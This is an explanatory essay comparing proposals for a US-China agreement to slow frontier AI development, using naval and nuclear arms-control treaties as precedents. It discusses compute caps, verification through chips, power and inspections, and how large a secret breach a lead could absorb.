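The best-known agreement to fix a ratio is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships that they could hardly afford. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. It also stopped nearly all construction of new capital ships for ten years. Scher and colleagues note that the signatories had to scrap dozens of ships, which the treaty listed by name.

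Japan had wanted a ratio of 10:7 with the United States. American codebreakers read the Japanese delegation's telegrams and learned that Tokyo would settle for 10:6, so the Americans held out for that. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Without strong bases there, the larger navies would have had trouble fighting near Japan, which made a smaller Japanese fleet safer than the ratio suggests. Japan accepted the lower ratio because it received this concession. In an AI agreement, relief from export controls might be a similar concession to China.

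The treaty slowed the building of battleships for more than a decade, but it limited only the size of cruisers, not their number. Navies soon began building cruisers of almost exactly the permitted 10,000 tons. The United States and Japan also turned unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, which the treaty allowed within limits. A further treaty in 1930 restricted cruisers, destroyers and submarines too. The negotiators had concentrated on battleships, but an editor's note in Prasad and Welch's article says many people were shocked in the Second World War at how much carriers mattered compared with battleships. A limit on training compute could likewise restrict the wrong thing if developers switched to better algorithms, or to models that use more compute on each answer.

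Many Japanese naval officers never accepted the ratio, which they saw as an insult. In 1934 Japan asked to replace it with a common upper limit for every navy. Britain and the United States refused, Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. Japan had become far more militaristic by then and might have abandoned any treaty, but the change it asked for would have ended the guaranteed lead that the ratio gave Britain and the United States.

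### What inspectors added

The naval powers relied on one another's declarations, and both Japan and Italy built cruisers that were heavier than they admitted. START I, the nuclear arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, relied much less on trust. It limited each country to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The two arsenals were already roughly equal, so neither country had a lead to give up.

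According to Scher and colleagues, the two sides exchanged the locations of their weapons and diagrams of the sites, shared data from missile tests, and promised not to interfere with each other's spy satellites. They carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years.

Inspectors can tell whether a government is keeping an agreement, but they can't give it a reason to continue. In *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 blog post, Scott Alexander recalls that the successor treaty, New START, broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. He mentions it because he thinks an AI agreement might last a decade or two at most, so its supporters need a plan for using that time.

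### Five proposals

Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, have drafted a full treaty. Members of the AI Futures Project have made three other proposals: Plan A, an agreement with China; Plan B, in case China refuses; and caps on research compute, which they designed for American companies but would like to extend to China. In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, the venture capitalist Albert Wenger suggests the simplest limit, which is on electric power for new data centers.

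| Proposal | What it limits | How governments would check | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Large training runs, and research that would make AI more capable | Declared chips, inspectors, interviews with researchers | Sanctions, then sabotage or force as a last resort |
| Plan A | Capabilities, under a shared ceiling that rises | Mutual audits of data centers, published research | If the deal collapses, destruction of data centers built since it began |
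| Plan B | The pace of American companies | No mutual checks | No agreement to breach; the United States speeds up if China gets too close |
| Research compute caps | The share of compute that companies use to improve models | Auditors inside companies, monitoring devices in data centers | Penalties for companies; nothing specific for a government that cheats |
| Wenger's power limit | Gigawatts of new data centers | Declared sites, chip accounts, inspections | Nothing specified |

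The draft treaty bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Companies may keep offering the models they already have. Within 120 days, each country must declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full efficiency, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so a group whose cluster is too small to be declared couldn't do much with today's methods.

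Enforcement is the weak part. A suspected country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after a council unanimously approves the inspection. At first the council consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The other would then be left with its own intelligence gathering and a right to take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. Members promise not to retaliate against these actions, but a nuclear power might do so anyway if its data centers were attacked. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, but a government that has decided to race has no obvious reason to comply.

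Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They think this is better than racing, which they believe could kill everyone. They also warn that if only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years, so the two would have to bring the rest of the world into the treaty.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 by restraining their AI development. The two governments move their chips into data centers that both can audit, and raise the limit on AI capabilities at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is about as good as the best human experts, and use that AI to work on alignment.

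Plan A gives up the American lead on purpose. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that he wants other companies and countries to reach the frontier because he fears a world in which a few chief executives or one president control the best AI. Alexander says the project expects China to agree partly because it is losing, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor".

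If talks failed, Lifland would fall back on Plan B, in which the United States slows down unilaterally and tries to slow China by means other than an agreement. The size of the American lead would limit how much time the plan could gain.

The AI Futures Project suggests capping research compute by having companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. A percentage cap is a ratio agreement: if American companies had seven times as much compute as Chinese companies, they could still use seven times as much to make their models more capable. Of the proposals that China would have to sign, this one would do the most to preserve the American lead.

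But a percentage cap becomes less strict as companies buy more chips. Suppose companies now use half their compute to improve models, and their total compute doubles every nine months. A 5% cap would cut research compute to a tenth of its present level and slow research to about a third of its normal speed. After two and a half years, total compute would have grown tenfold, and the permitted 5% would be as much as companies use for research today. The two governments would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit total compute as well.

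Wenger would limit the total, at least roughly. He argues that large data centers are easier to find than uranium enrichment plants, and that AI companies would benefit from a slowdown because their customers haven't yet absorbed the models they can already buy, though he does expect the stock market to fall as a result. His plan leaves open how to divide the new gigawatts, which would greatly affect the lead. If the United States has 70 units of compute and China has 10, and each adds 20, the ratio falls from 7:1 to 3:1. If each adds the same percentage, the ratio doesn't change. Owners could also add compute without using more power by replacing the chips in existing data centers with more efficient ones.

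### Finding chips, and finding ideas

Each government would have to check that the other's declared data centers were doing only what their owners claimed, and that there were no undeclared ones. Chips are the natural thing to count because only a few companies can design or make the best ones. Alexander says the AI Futures Project thinks sales records and searches could locate 98.5% of existing chips.

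Smuggling is a reason for caution. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers have already brought more computing power into China than a secret project gets in one branch of the Plan A scenario, where it has the equivalent of 500,000 H100s. China might declare most of the smuggled chips, but if it didn't, American sales records wouldn't show where they had gone. Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026) describes a report that American officials believed DeepSeek had a data center in Inner Mongolia full of Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, but weren't sure how it had obtained them.

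Electricity use provides a separate check. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so 500,000 of them would need about 700 megawatts, more than twice what Huawei's Horinger data center may have for its AI computers. Satellites could detect the heat from a single site of that size. Seventy sites of 10 megawatts each would be much harder to tell from ordinary factories and data centers, although training one model across all of them would be slower and more difficult.

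Inspectors could limit training inside a declared data center because chips exchange much more data when they train a model than when they run one. If the owner replaced the fast cables between chips with slow ones, the chips could still serve customers but would be nearly useless for large-scale training. Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost a few billion dollars and add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data center. Alexander says the equipment would take a year or two to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site or owners would have to switch their chips off.

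*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) is fairly optimistic about checking agreements on AI but finds severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. An agreement could therefore slow frontier research in both countries while their armies kept putting existing models into drones.

Better algorithms are harder to detect than chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At full efficiency, 16 H100s would need about six years to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 with the original methods. After three more years of progress at that rate, they would need less than three months. The draft treaty therefore bans some research and would have inspectors interview researchers and track their jobs. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ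 about 5,000 researchers, few enough that monitoring them is conceivable, though unpleasant.

Plan A would require companies to publish their research instead. Secret work would then stand out more, but a hidden project could use everything the open projects discovered. Neither approach would reliably detect a few people developing a very good idea on ordinary computers.

One assumption in the draft treaty is also out of date. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models would do little to bring superintelligence closer, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Now that AI is speeding up AI research, inspectors would also have to check what the models in a data center were working on. Scher and colleagues warned that such checks would be more invasive and might become impossible if governments waited too long.

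### How much cheating can a lead absorb?

If China breaks an agreement while it is seven months behind, the lead gives the United States some time to notice and respond before China overtakes it.

Suppose an agreement lets each country use a quarter of its compute for research, so that both run at half speed, but China secretly uses more. The same square-root rule then gives China's speed from its permitted and secret compute combined. The table shows how long China would take to overtake the United States if the United States didn't notice, both under this agreement and under one that stops research completely.

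| Share of China's compute used secretly | Time to overtake if the agreement halves both speeds | Time to overtake if the agreement stops both countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 39 years | nearly 5 years |
| 10% | over 6 years | 22 months |
| One-third | 27 months | 12 months |
| All other compute, in an open breach | 14 months | 7 months |

These figures are rough, but they suggest that inspectors don't have to find every chip, and that a complete stop is more fragile than a slowdown because a small secret project gains more on a country that has stopped.

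An open breach is more dangerous but easier to see. If the United States took three months to notice one and three more to get its research back to full speed, it would lose three months of its lead under the half-speed agreement and six under the complete stop. A four-month lead, the low end of current estimates, would cover the loss only under the half-speed agreement.

If both countries are held to the same ceiling, the US lead eventually disappears, and so does the insurance it provides against cheating. If both were then progressing at half speed, a country that secretly used a third of its compute would gain about three months a year on the other. After two years undetected, it would be about as far ahead as the United States is now.

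China would have more to fear from American cheating than the United States would from Chinese cheating. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, so 1.5% of American compute equals about 10% of China's. If the agreement preserved the American lead, an American violator would also start seven months ahead. Under a ratio agreement, China would therefore need better verification of American compliance than the United States would need of Chinese compliance.

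The estimates are most likely to be wrong if AI research speeds itself up, or if chips pile up while an agreement is in force. After a long pause, a country with ten times as much compute could cover a seven-month gap in little more than two months. Kokotajlo expects total compute to grow tenfold or even a hundredfold during a long agreement, which is why Plan A would destroy the new data centers if the deal collapsed.

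The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of a country's compute would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. That is a much harder goal than passing today's best American models, so the estimate is consistent with the shorter times in the table. But *Additional research for Plan A*, a list of open questions from the same group, acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects and says team members had different intuitions about them.

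### Amodei and the skeptics

Amodei is open to a verified slowdown with China, which is the third step in his September essay. But in November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so he would be more likely to support a joint speed limit than the draft treaty.

Prasad and Welch fear that a brief period of equality might tempt Xi to move against Taiwan, which is a reason not to hold both countries to the same limit. They wrote soon after GPT-4 came out and allowed an exception if concerns about safety became "overwhelming". Plan A tries to avoid the problem by making equality permanent, so that Xi would have no reason to act before it ended. But if the agreement failed after China had caught up, the United States would return to the race without a lead, and many more companies would be able to compete.

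Semafor reports that other critics, who support faster AI development, dismissed Plan A because they don't accept that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Governments could reach an agreement without believing that, but both would have to think the danger is large enough to justify the economic cost and either the leader losing its lead or the other country promising to stay behind. Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A or something like it only a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does.

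Governments could prepare to verify a slowdown before deciding whether they want one. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the verification tools. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes that governments set thresholds for automated AI research in advance and slow it down only if companies cross them.

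Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* uses nuclear testing as its model. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty didn't come into force until 1990, partly because US officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988, scientists from each country took their instruments to the other's test site and measured a real explosion there. American and Chinese engineers could similarly test whether inspectors at a data center can tell training from ordinary use without learning the owner's secrets.
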